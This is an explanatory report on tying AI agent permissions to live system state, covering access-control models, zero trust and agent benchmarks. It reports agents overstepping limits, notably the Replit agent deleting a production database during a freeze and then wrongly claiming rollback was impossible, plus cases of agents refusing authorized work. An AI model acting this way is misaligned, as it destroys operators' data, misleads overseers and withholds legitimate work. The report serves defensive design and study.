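# Conditioning AI agent permissions on live system state rather than agent identity

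## How an AI agent gets permission to act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as querying a database, sending a message or restarting a server. Whoever runs the agent has to decide which actions it may take. Traditionally, they base that decision on agent identity, meaning the verified name and role of the agent and the user on whose behalf it acts. A state-conditioned permission also depends on system state, meaning the current condition of the system the agent acts on, including its load, its health, any open incident and any freeze on changes. The permission holds only while specified facts about that state are true. For example, an agent that may restart a server when traffic is low may have to wait, or ask a person, when traffic is high.

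How an agent gets permission matters most for operations agents, which maintain live computer systems. Microsoft sells one, the Azure SRE Agent (site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services up), which became generally available in March 2026. Microsoft built it to solve its own operational problems first, according to *What's new in Azure SRE Agent in the GA release* (dchelupati, 2026).

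### One request from start to finish

Suppose an operations agent for a web shop finds an outdated security patch on one of the shop's three server groups and decides to take the group out of service to update its machines. The language model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names an operation ("drain") and a target ("server group B"). Nothing has happened to the servers yet. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the model as only proposing an action. The surrounding system still has to establish who is asking, decide whether to permit the action, enforce that decision and keep a record.

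The system first authenticates the agent by checking its credential to establish which agent is calling. On Azure, this credential belongs to a "managed identity", an account that, according to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, is created with the agent and saves its users from handling passwords. Authorization, the next step, is deciding whether that agent may take the specific action it requests. An agent can have a valid credential and still lack authority for a particular request.

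The enforcement point sits between the agent and the servers. It holds the drain call and requests a decision from the decision point, which evaluates the organization's policy and returns allow, deny or ask a person. The enforcement point then lets the call through or stops it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells this arrangement for agents. Its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts traffic between agent and tools and checks each request against stored policies. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* describes a checkpoint that runs before each tool call and can return allow, deny or ask. Both checks run outside the model's reasoning, so the same rule applies even if the agent has reasoned badly or picked up malicious instructions from a web page.

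*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) now standardizes the question that passes between the two components. The question must name a subject (the user or machine it is about), an action and a resource, and it can include a context field describing the environment of the request. For the web shop, the subject is the operations agent, the action is "drain" and the resource is server group B. The reply is true or false and can include extra information, such as the reason. It has no third value for "ask a person", so a system that wants that outcome can send a refusal with an instruction to ask one. The standard's own example similarly uses a refusal to demand stronger authentication.

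### Roles and attributes

The oldest way to write the policy is an access control list, which names the identities that may use a given resource. The *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that the resource's owner makes this decision before any request arrives. The decision stands until somebody revisits it, and users accumulate privileges when nobody removes them from the lists.

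In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "database operator", and assigns users to roles. NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC* credits David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn with formalizing the model in 1992. The model became a US standard in 2004. Azure's operations agent works this way. Its owner picks one of two permission levels when the agent is created. "Reader" lets the agent view resources, logs and metrics, while "Privileged" adds roles that let it make changes. If one of those roles covers server group B, the system allows the drain.

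Attribute-based access control decides each request when it is made, using facts about the subject, the action, the resource and, if the policy requires it, the environment. In NIST's example, a coarse rule lets employees read a file, a finer one lets only employees on project A read it, and a still finer one limits them to office hours. NIST calls office hours an environment condition, a changing factor that is independent of both the subject and the resource. Its other examples include location, threat level and temperature. Access control lists and roles are in some ways special cases of this scheme, with identity or role as the only attribute.

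An administrator could in principle get the same effect with roles alone, by creating "operator on a quiet night", "operator during an incident" and so on, but the number of roles grows quickly. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) note in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* that *n* yes-or-no attributes can combine in 2ⁿ ways, so ten attributes may require 1,024 roles, or 1,024 rules in a purely attribute-based system. They propose splitting the attributes by how fast they change. If four of the ten are fairly static (job, skills, office) and six are dynamic (such as time of day), the static ones need at most 16 roles and the dynamic ones at most 64 rules. System state would count as a dynamic attribute.

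### Adding state to the rule

An identity rule, whether it uses lists or roles, has three inputs:

*allow = f(subject, action, resource)*

A state-conditioned rule has four:

*allow = f(subject, action, resource, state at time t)*

Suppose the web shop's three server groups are the same size and share traffic evenly. At 3 a.m. each runs at 20 percent of capacity. If the agent drains group B, the other two take over its share and rise to 30 percent, which no customer will notice. At peak load each group runs at 80 percent. The same drain would then push the other two to 120 percent of capacity, and the shop would slow down or fail.

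The identity rule receives the same agent, operation and server group as inputs in both cases, so it must either allow both drains or forbid both. Describing the agent in more detail does not help, because the agent is the same at both hours. A simple rule that also uses the fourth input can separate the cases. For example, it could allow a drain only if the remaining groups would stay below 70 percent of capacity, which would permit the 3 a.m. request and reject the one at peak.

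The time of day is only a proxy for the condition that matters. A rule that permitted drains between 1 and 5 a.m. would decide this pair of requests correctly, but it would also permit a drain during an incident in those hours. Microsoft's worked example of its agent on duty is an incident at 3:47 a.m., with memory on a production service at 94 percent and climbing.

A policy system may also have a context field that includes nothing about system state. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a sample rule in Cedar, the policy language of its agent gateway, that lets a user named John process refunds below $500. In AWS's example of how a tool call is converted into an authorization request, the context holds the order number and the refund amount, both copied from the agent's call. The rule is more precise than a role, but it would give the same result whether the payment system was healthy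 or in an outage.

Telemetry is the data a running system produces about its own operation, and other software infers system state mainly from it. It comes in three kinds: logs record single events with their times; metrics are numbers sampled at intervals, such as load or error rate; and traces record the path of one request through all the services that handle it.

Some facts, such as a change freeze, come from records that people keep. Either way, the facts have to reach the decision point. In NIST's scheme, a separate component called the policy information point retrieves them. Gazitt and colleagues observe that many decision points store no data and rely on the enforcement point to send everything relevant with the request. Their standard does not cover state management, so each organization has to build that part itself.

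### State narrows what identity grants

These designs still check the agent's identity, because low load alone doesn't justify letting an unknown program drain servers. NIST also warns that an organization could lose accountability if it bases decisions on attributes without tracking which subject made which request. The usual design allows an action only if it passes both the identity check and the state check.

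Kuhn and colleagues give this a compact form. Let *P* be the set of permissions that come with the subject's active roles, and *R* the set that the attribute rules currently allow. The subject then has

*permissions = P ∩ R*

that is, only what appears in both sets. Suppose the operations agent's role covers reading metrics, adding capacity, restarting machines and draining groups. At peak load the attribute rules might allow only the first two for anyone. The agent keeps those two, and gets the others back when load falls. If the rules happened to allow something outside its role, such as changing a firewall, it would gain nothing, because attribute rules in this design can only take permissions away. An auditor can thus read the most an agent could ever do straight from its roles, without working through every possible state of the system.

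Limiting an agent to its role's permissions reduces flexibility, since no emergency can give the agent a permission that its role lacks. Kuhn and colleagues also describe a looser arrangement, dynamic roles, in which attributes select the role itself. An open incident could then move an agent into a role with more permissions. To determine the most an agent could be allowed to do, an auditor would have to combine the permissions of every role that some condition might select.

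Deployed systems already combine checks in this way, though the second check is often something other than state. Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications across many machines, puts each request through three stages. Switch's *Access Control* summarizes them as who you are, whether you are allowed to do this, and whether it follows the rules. If any module in the third stage rejects a request, Kubernetes refuses it immediately, even if the second stage allowed it. Azure's operations agent has a "run mode", which determines whether it asks for approval or acts alone, and the agent can act only when both the run mode and its permissions are satisfied. Azure also has management locks, including a read-only lock that blocks changes to a resource whatever the agent's permissions or run mode. This is close to a state condition, but the lock reflects an administrator's setting rather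 than a reading of the system.

In that product, permission still depends mostly on the agent's identity. Microsoft describes the agent's actions as "constrained only by the permissions assigned to its managed identity", although the same page lists several further blocks, on deletions for example. None of these blocks depends on load or on whether an incident is open. The agent goes through the same permission check in a chat, during an incident and on a scheduled run. The approval step does vary, and it can become less strict during an incident. Incident response plans default to autonomous mode, although Microsoft advises having a person review each action in production incidents. An administrator who thought of it could presumably write a hook that reads current load and refuses a drain.

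### Why agents sharpen the problem

The weakness of identity rules predates AI agents, since a maintenance script can also drain a server group at peak load. But engineers can read a script in advance and schedule it for a quiet hour. Surapani and colleagues contrast the usual service account, which runs a stable program against predefined resources, with an agent that turns a goal into calls and picks its tools as it goes. Microsoft advertises this flexibility as an advantage over scripts, because its agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another. The administrator who grants the role therefore doesn't know which of the permitted actions the agent will take, or when.

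NIST has asked the public about this difficulty. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish "least privilege", granting no more than a task needs, for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. It still frames the problem in terms of identity. It covers the question of whether policies can change when an agent's context changes, but its example is an agent that gains new tools and data, and it does not mention the condition of the system the agent acts on.

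In autonomous mode, the agent acts as soon as it has chosen a fix, which removes a delay that can serve as an unplanned safeguard. Microsoft estimates that after a five-minute investigation, a human engineer needs another ten minutes to open the portal, find the resource and click through the confirmations. The company presents this time as waste, and mostly it is, but it also gives the engineer a chance to notice, for example, that traffic has doubled.

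Agents can also work for a long time on one grant of permission. Many get their authority through OAuth, a common standard that lets a user authorize an application to act on their behalf. The application then presents a token as proof. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay fixed once a server has issued it. An agent that receives its token at 3 a.m. and works through a list of repairs until noon therefore keeps the permissions it got overnight, even after daytime traffic begins. Ibrahim and Li want each check to consider current circumstances, and Surapani and colleagues favor issuing authority only when a specific action needs it. Both proposals draw on zero trust, a security design that checks each request rather than granting access based on network location or past approval alone.

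Microsoft's agent examines memory use and recent deployments before it proposes a restart. But Surapani and colleagues assume that even a capable agent can't be relied on to check the load itself and hold off. They treat language models as "unreliable authorization subjects", whose output the decision point should weigh as one input among others.

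## What identity checks miss, and whether agents notice it themselves

Two incidents from 2025 help test whether operators need state checks. In each, an AI agent reportedly destroyed part of a live system using permissions it already had, with no attacker involved. A simpler explanation for both than a missing state check is that nobody should have given the agent those permissions.

### The Replit deletion

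Replit sells a service in which an agent builds apps from users' plain-language descriptions. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,190 company profiles. According to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025), the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production, the live system that real users depend on.

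That freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent. SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters, but nothing between the agent and the database checked whether a freeze was on. On July 20, Lemkin complained in a public post that apps like Replit offered no way to enforce one. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes him as saying that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after that post.

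When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked at empty query results. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. The Stack, a technology news site, thought the affair overblown and criticized Lemkin for taking the model's word about recovery.

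Before the incident, Lemkin had not realized that a single database served both testing and live use. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test and production databases, improve its rollback tools and add a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the test database reach production when the user publishes the app, but Replit first flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

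A narrower identity grant of this kind would have stopped the deletion with or without a freeze, but it was not available to Lemkin at the time. Testing and live use shared one database, and an agent without write access to it could not have built the app. Replit had to separate the databases before it could narrow the grant.

An enforced freeze would have stopped the deletion too. It is about the simplest state condition possible, a yes-or-no flag that a person sets. While the flag is on, the enforcement point would refuse every write, however the agent had interpreted its warnings. The freeze would also have stopped the code changes of July 20, which separate databases would not have prevented. SaaStr judged that separation would have prevented the deletion entirely but that planning-only mode "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes".

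But a freeze protects a system only while it is on. Lemkin had worked with the agent for more than 100 hours, and it could have deleted live data whenever no freeze was on. Separation is therefore the better remedy for the lost database, and the state check is better only for the smaller problem of the broken freeze.

### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, went down for 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change the system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions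 of the engineers operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon disputes the cause, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." It argues that a misconfigured role could do the same damage through any developer tool or by hand. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and says it received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default. The newspaper described a second incident involving another Amazon coding tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false.

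The two accounts of the December outage overlap, since an engineer can hold too broad a role and an agent working under that role can then delete something it shouldn't. Much of the dispute is about whether to blame the role or the agent. Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted a production environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

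Amazon's version gives less support to state checks. If the identity check failed because the role was misconfigured, a correct role would have blocked the deletion at any hour. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, also had little to do with system state.

Whether a state check would have helped depends on the condition it used. Neither account mentions a freeze, an open incident or unusual load, so a rule based on any of those might have let the deletion through. A rule against deleting an environment that is still receiving customer requests would have stopped it, even with the misconfigured role. People can also get state rules wrong, but when an action has to pass both checks, it takes two mistakes rather than one to cause an outage.

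The dispute resurfaced in March 2026, when Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages on its website and app. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. CNBC reported that the reference disappeared from the document before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was again a user error, which its systems had allowed to spread too far.

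### Would narrower permissions have been enough?

The answer is probably yes for these two incidents. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, and that "AI or not", such access needs peer review. SaaStr likewise concludes that companies must keep production and development completely separate and restrict agents to development by default.

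Narrow roles also have practical advantages over state checks. An administrator can test a narrow role before the agent runs. The role needs no telemetry, so it keeps working when a sensor fails or a reading arrives late, and it can't suddenly take away a permission during an emergency. For a coding agent, production access is mostly a convenience, so removing it does little harm. A company whose coding agent can still delete the live database should remove that permission before it writes rules about load.

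Separation depends on somebody correctly recording which resources are live. Nolan's 2026 article describes how this went wrong for Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation mixed up real resources with ones that were safe to delete. It erased the production network, services and database, which held years of course data, instead of cleaning up duplicates. Grigorev eventually restored the data with help from AWS support.

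Permission to delete only duplicates would not have helped if it relied on the same mistaken record. Checking the running system, such as whether the database was still answering queries, would have provided independent evidence. Separate production credentials would also have worked, provided the new laptop did not have them.

The argument for least privilege is weaker for operations agents, because changing production is their job. The web shop's agent has to drain server group B to patch it, and it can't do this on a test copy instead. Its owner can narrow the role a good deal, for instance by forbidding deletions and allowing it to drain only one group at a time, but the role would still permit the same drain at 3 a.m. and at peak load. Peer review would help if the reviewer checks the load, but the agent would have to wait for a person each time. Controls that check current conditions,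 such as Google's gate on production changes, are meant for this kind of work.

In both the Replit deletion and the Cost Explorer outage, the agent had more access than its work required, so neither is a clear example of what identity checks miss. They are good evidence for least privilege, but the argument for state checks has to rest mainly on cases where agents have a good reason to hold production permissions.

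### Telling an agent a rule and enforcing it

Even for those agents, an operator could skip the state check, put the rule in the agent's instructions, give it access to the metrics and trust it to hold off at a bad time. This takes little work, and a capable agent might also notice dangers that nobody thought to write a rule about. The Replit incident shows that an agent can ignore such an instruction, but one case from 2025 isn't enough to tell how often agents do.

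*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) measured how often an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in test episodes that posed a threat. Without the relevant policy in its instructions, the agent made such calls in over 98 percent of these episodes. With the policy, it did so in 15 percent, or 13 percent in subject areas outside the main set. A separate guard model, trained to check each call, lowered the rate to about 8 percent and rejected fewer harmless requests than the agent did when regulating itself.

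*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule that exists only in a prompt a "Pretty Please" request. It accepts that some policies, such as a ban on sycophancy, are too vague for anything better than a model's judgment. It objects to relying on a prompt when the policy has a concrete definition and software could enforce it exactly. A code freeze fits that description, but "avoid risky changes when the system is under strain" doesn't until somebody defines strain with a number.

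The most direct comparison between instructed and enforced restraint comes from Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*. They gave an agent a project, such as a purchase with steps for requesting quotes, choosing a vendor and placing the order. The agent had to carry out each step once, when asked, after the steps it depended on. Users also cancelled steps, mentioned finished ones again and sometimes ordered a step redone. The researchers kept the project and the model the same and changed only how the agent learned the state of the task:

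| How the state reached the agent | Share of episodes fully correct |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation so far | 0.38 |
| An accurate checklist, updated every turn | 0.55 |
| A direct instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 0.84 |
| The same instruction, plus a gate that refused wrong steps | 0.98 |

The checklist result is the most relevant to an agent that reads a load dashboard, because the agent acted against correct information it had evidently read. In one episode, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking for a redo. The agent wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist", then carried it out again.

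These figures come from an open model, Qwen3-235B, running without step-by-step reasoning. When it reasoned before each turn, direct instructions and the gate no longer produced significantly different results. Among the three models tested, reasoning made a written record reliable only for the most capable one. The advantage of enforcement may therefore shrink as models improve.

A gate can also do harm. In another benchmark, the right moment to act depended on free text, which the software behind the gate sometimes misinterpreted. Showing the agent the record worked at least as well there as either kind of gate, and enforcing the mistaken judgment made a smaller model perform worse than it did with no help. Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement helps when violations are frequent and the recorded state is enough to identify them. The recorded state should usually be enough to tell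 whether a drain would overload the other servers, provided the readings are accurate.

An agent that tries to follow a policy can still break it if it can't see a fact the policy depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The assistant shares all three files, including a planning document restricted to personnel staff and managers. Nothing in the file's name or the tool's response reveals the restriction. Wu and Gong tested five models on 60 risky cases of this sort, and each broke the policy in 54 to 59 of them.

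Wu and Gong then put a checker between the agent and its tools and gave the checker the missing information. For each proposed action, the checker copies its record of the organization, applies the action to the copy and tests whether the result breaks a rule. The web shop's drain rule looks ahead in a similar way. The checker judged 93 percent of the models' runs correctly, compared with 69 percent for a filter that looked only at content. Wu and Gong built both the checker's records and the test cases, and they describe the conditions as favorable, whereas a company's real records would have gaps.

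### Whether agents look before they act

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested agents that could find the facts determining whether a request was authorized if they looked in the right place. Each task pairs two simulated companies. The user's request is the same in both, but a record in the company's systems makes it authorized in one and unauthorized in the other. For example, an agent in the accounts department receives a request to pay an invoice to a new recipient, who has passed verification in one company and failed it in the other. The agent has to find the payment policy, check the verification record and only then open the recipient's confidential bank details.

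An agent passes a pair only if it completes the work in the authorized company and does no harm in either. An agent that always refuses or always agrees scores zero, and one that chooses between the two at random would pass a quarter of the pairs. Scoring uses logs of the agent's actions, so an improper read still counts even if the agent ends by refusing.

Zhao and Lin ran 11 model configurations on 100 such tasks. The best, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8 percent of pairs, and the weakest passed 10.3 percent. Most violations in the unauthorized companies happened before the agent had the evidence to decide. Of these violations, 78.3 percent were premature reads, in which the agent opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to. Another 12.4 percent were writes or disclosures without sufficient evidence. Only 9.3 percent were wrong decisions made after the agent had seen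 sufficient evidence.

Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3 percent of pairs, practically the same as Astra, but the two models failed in opposite ways:

| Percent | Gemini 4 Neon | GPT 6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs passed, all 100 tasks | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| Pairs passed, 42 tasks that restrict reading | 10.3 | 72.2 |
| Pairs passed, other 58 tasks | 94.8 | 50.9 |
| Unauthorized requests where it only read too early | 34.3 | 5.7 |
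| Authorized requests completed | 91.7 | 66.8 |
| Authorized requests explicitly refused or deferred | 7.3 | 31.8 |

Neon searches widely and early. In about 46 percent of its runs, it opened a protected record before or while looking up the policy. Its searches gave it nearly complete information, and it never went on to carry out a prohibited action. But where reading the record was itself prohibited, opening it was already a violation. Gemini 4 Carbon behaved similarly.

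Astra looked up the policy before acting in 93 percent of its runs and rarely opened a protected record too soon. But it often stopped searching too early and refused work that another lookup would have shown to be legitimate. In 58 percent of its failures on authorized requests, it had not gathered enough evidence. GPT 6.2 Sol was even more cautious, refusing or deferring 45.2 percent of authorized requests.

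To find out why agents read too early, Zhao and Lin wrote a separate set of 24 tasks and finalized it before running any model on it. On the 12 tasks that restrict reading, four models passed between 30.6 and 86.1 percent of pairs without help. They then added a checklist of about sixty words that named the policy and the conditions to confirm, without indicating whether those conditions held. Pass rates rose to between 97.2 and 100 percent. The models found the facts and applied the rule correctly once told what to check, but had difficulty realizing beforehand that they needed to check.

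This experiment was small. Across all 24 tasks, only the gain for the weakest model, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Zhao and Lin also did not test a general reminder to check authorization first, so it is unclear whether the specific wording mattered. They used trial runs of models to decide which tasks to keep in the 100-task set, and they caution against treating its scores as absolute levels.

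### From business records to live load

The deciding facts in DeputyBench are business records, such as a customer's consent or the result of a verification. Its results therefore apply only in part to checks on system state, such as load readings or open incidents.

The 78.3 percent figure probably does not carry over to operations agents, which can normally read metrics as often as they like and so can't commit a violation by reading them too early. The tasks without reading restrictions are a better guide, and some of the results on them support leaving the decision to the agent. In the smaller set, all four models passed all 12 such tasks without help. In the 100-task set, results on such tasks ranged from 94.8 percent for Neon down to 13.8 percent for the weakest configuration. An operator who relies on the agent's judgment therefore depends heavily on the choice of model, and may have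 to test that judgment again with every upgrade.

Excessive caution could matter more in operations than in an office. An agent that refuses a legitimate restart during an outage keeps customers waiting for service, whereas somebody can approve a legitimate payment it refused later that day.

Load is also harder to judge than a business record. An agent can read the answer directly from a verification record, but the web shop's agent has to work out from three load readings how a drain would affect the other two groups. Traffic can also double between the agent's check and its action, whereas the deciding record in DeputyBench stays the same for the whole task. Both differences seem likely to make the agent's job harder, but the benchmark does not measure how agents handle them.

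As Zhao and Lin acknowledge, a checklist presumes that somebody already knows which conditions apply. An operator who can write "confirm that the remaining groups would stay below 70 percent of capacity" has already done much of the work of writing an enforceable rule. Leaving the check to the agent mainly saves the operator from connecting the decision point to the load readings. Once connected, the decision point will apply the rule to every request.

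Zhao and Lin regard the agent's judgment as one layer of defense and think business systems must still enforce authorization themselves. An operator can use both layers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the gate gave the agent the implications of the task's state each turn and blocked any step that conflicted with them.

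## Zero trust and access rules that read current conditions

Since the early 2000s, researchers have proposed several access control models that can base decisions on current conditions as well as on who is asking. They designed these models mostly for people reading files and web pages, so the models need some adjustment for an agent that takes servers out of service.

### Usage control

*The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) broadens access control into usage control (UCON), where a decision can depend on authorizations, obligations and conditions. Authorizations are rules about attributes of the subject and the object, such as the agent's role and the owner of a server. Obligations are actions someone must take, such as accepting a license agreement. Conditions are facts about the environment rather than the subject or object. Park and Sandhu's examples include the time,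 system load and the system's security status (normal, high alert or under attack).

The system can check any of these before a use begins, while it continues, or both. Traditional access control checks only beforehand, and Park and Sandhu noted that ongoing checks were rare in practice. Ongoing checks matter for an operations agent because its jobs can outlast the conditions that justified them. For example, patching server group B might start at 3 a.m. and take several hours, running into the morning.

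In UCON's notation, the web shop could write its drain rule in two parts. Let *L* be the shop's total traffic, as a percentage of what one server group can handle, and let *n* be the number of groups in service. The rule for starting is

*allowed(agent, group B, drain) ⇒ L/(n − 1) < 70 and no incident is open*

Once group B is out of service and *n* has fallen by one, the rule for continuing is

*stopped(agent, group B, drain) ⇐ L/n ≥ 70 or an incident is open*

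The arrow in the starting rule means a drain requires these conditions, so a separate role check can still refuse it. In the continuing rule, either fact is enough to end the permission. At 3 a.m., with each of the three groups at 20 percent, *L* is 60 and the drain can start. If the work is still running when *L* reaches 140, the two remaining groups hit 70 percent and the agent loses its permission, although nothing about the agent has changed.

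The screen can go blank when a reader's right to an e-book lapses, but when an agent's right to drain group B lapses, the group is still out of service and some of its machines may be halfway through an update. The shop therefore also needs a rule for what happens next, such as finishing the current machine and returning the rest to service. An ongoing obligation could help. In Park and Sandhu's example, a user must click an advertisement every 30 minutes to stay connected. Similarly, the agent could have to confirm every ten minutes that it can still bring group B back.

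UCON also covers attributes that change through use. For example, buying an e-book reduces the reader's prepaid credit, which may rule out the next purchase. Conditions in UCON can't change this way, because Park and Sandhu assume that individual subjects don't directly control them. That assumption suits the time of day but fits server load poorly, because the agent raises the load on the other groups when it drains one.

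The difference matters when two agents act at once. Suppose each group runs at 30 percent, and two agents ask at the same moment to drain different groups. Both requests pass because each, checked separately, would leave two groups at 45 percent, but together they leave one group at 90 percent. The shop can prevent this by storing *n* as an attribute of its server pool and reducing it as soon as it approves a drain. The second request then fails because the check shows it would leave one group at 90 percent. Park and Sandhu accept that the line between attributes and conditions is fuzzy and leave the choice to the system's designer.

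They also leave out how often the system should repeat an ongoing check and how it gets trustworthy, timely values, treating both as implementation questions. These questions have turned out to be hard. According to *Specifying a Usage Control System*, a later paper on an extended version of the model, continuous authorization makes it significantly more complex to specify what a system should do. Casbin, an open-source authorization library, offers the model only through an extension that adds sessions and continuous monitoring to the core library, according to its documentation page *Usage Control (UCON)*.

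### Rules tied to a threat level

A working system used some of these ideas a year before UCON was published. In *Integrated Access Control and Intrusion Detection for Web Servers* (2003), Ryutov, Neuman and colleagues argued that access policy should depend on the current state of the system, such as time of day, system load and threat level. They built a policy component for the Apache web server, whose own access rules covered little more than passwords and network addresses.

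In their main example, an intrusion detection system, which watches for signs of attack, supplies a threat level of low, medium or high. At the low level, some pages are open to everyone and others require a login. At medium, every visitor has to log in. At high, the server refuses all requests. This last rule is part of an organization-wide policy that local policies can only narrow further, so the owner of a single website can't make an exception. An administrator can instead let the organization-wide policy add permissions or replace local policies.

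The system can also tighten its own rules. If a request matches a known attack, the component refuses it, emails the administrator and adds the sender's address to a blacklist. Later requests from that address fail even if they use an unknown attack. Ryutov and colleagues warn that an intruder who impersonates someone else could use such automatic responses to shut out legitimate users.

The team measured how much time the policy checks added on an ordinary PC of that period. Policies with simple conditions, such as time and network address, added less than 20 percent to the time that Apache's own access check took. Policies that had to read files or verify a password added more than 50 percent. The delay was far longer for the first request to each server process, because the component had to load its settings. The team had also designed checks that would run during an operation, for example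 to catch a program using too much processor time, but had not finished building them.

A single system-wide threat level suits an attack on a public website, where refusing everybody for an hour may be the least bad option. It is crude for an operations agent because it would block a routine cleanup and an urgent repair alike, regardless of the harm caused by refusing them.

### Weighing need against risk

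Risk-adaptable access control takes that cost into account. The idea grew out of work on sharing military and intelligence information, where withholding a document can do as much damage as leaking it. The decision point estimates the risk of allowing a request, estimates the operational need for it, and allows the request if the need outweighs the risk. In its simplest form,

*allow if need(action, time t) > risk(action, time t)*

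Suppose the web shop's three groups each run at 50 percent. Draining one would push the others to 75 percent, so the fixed 70 percent rule blocks it. A risk-adaptable rule would compare the expected cost of draining with the expected cost of waiting. If the drain has a 2 percent chance of causing a $50,000 outage, its expected cost is $1,000. Delaying a routine patch until night might cost $100 in expected harm, so the patch waits. If attackers are already exploiting the hole that the patch closes, waiting might cost $5,000, so the drain goes ahead.

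These numbers are hard to estimate. The shop may have a reasonable estimate of what an hour of downtime costs, but the 2 percent is close to a guess, and if the true figure were 12 percent, the urgent drain would be a mistake too. Need is even harder to estimate, because whoever makes the request usually knows the most about it. An agent that has already decided on a repair, or has picked up malicious instructions, can describe any action as urgent. The shop would do better to judge urgency using a source the agent doesn't control, such as a published list of actively exploited flaws or an engineer's declaration.

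Rules can also loosen when the need is urgent, which makes the agent's maximum permissions harder to audit. One safeguard is to let urgency relax the load limit but never the role check. An emergency could then allow a drain at 75 percent load, but not a change to the firewall.

### The trust algorithm

Zero trust is now the best-known way of basing access decisions on current facts. Its standard description in the United States is NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), which compares traditional security to an airport where passengers can move freely among the gates once they have passed the checkpoint. Zero trust shrinks that trusted area by moving the checks as close as possible to each resource.

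NIST calls the calculation inside the decision point the trust algorithm, and groups its inputs into five categories:

| Input | What it covers | For the web shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access request | The resource and the requester's software | Drain group B, from an approved version of the agent |
| Subject database | Identity, attributes, privileges and sometimes past behavior | The operations role |
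| Asset database | Known status of devices, for comparison with the requesting device | The machine the agent runs on, with current patches |
| Resource requirements | Minimum requirements for access | Strong authentication from the internal network |
| Threat intelligence | Known attacks and malware | No current alert |

The algorithm can require a request to meet every fixed criterion for the resource, or it can combine these inputs into a weighted score and grant the request if the score exceeds a threshold. A low score can also reduce access rather than end it, for example by allowing an agent to read a file but not change it.

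The two methods can disagree about the same request. Suppose the shop adds a load check, which is not among NIST's inputs, and sets the passing threshold at 75 points. At peak load, the agent asks to drain group B:

| Check | Weight | Points at peak load |
|---|---|---|
| Valid credential and suitable role | 30 | 30 |
| Agent's machine has current patches | 20 | 20 |
| Request fits the agent's past behavior | 20 | 20 |
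| No threat alert | 10 | 10 |
| Remaining groups would stay below 70 percent | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** |

The score is 80, so the drain goes ahead and overloads the other two groups. Under fixed criteria, the failed load check alone would have stopped it.

Scores make sense when one kind of evidence can partly make up for another. A slightly outdated laptop is less worrying if its user has just passed a strong identity check. But a valid credential can't make up for a lack of capacity, because it doesn't reduce the load on the other servers. The shop could raise the weight of the load check to 25, so that any request failing it is denied, but the check would then work as a fixed criterion. It is probably better to treat capacity and change freezes as fixed criteria and reserve scores for doubts about the requester.

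Either method needs adjustment after launch. NIST expects an initial tuning phase in which the system refuses some legitimate requests. An organization can set the weights itself, or they may be part of a vendor's proprietary algorithm. If the algorithm is proprietary, the shop could have trouble finding out why its agent lost a permission.

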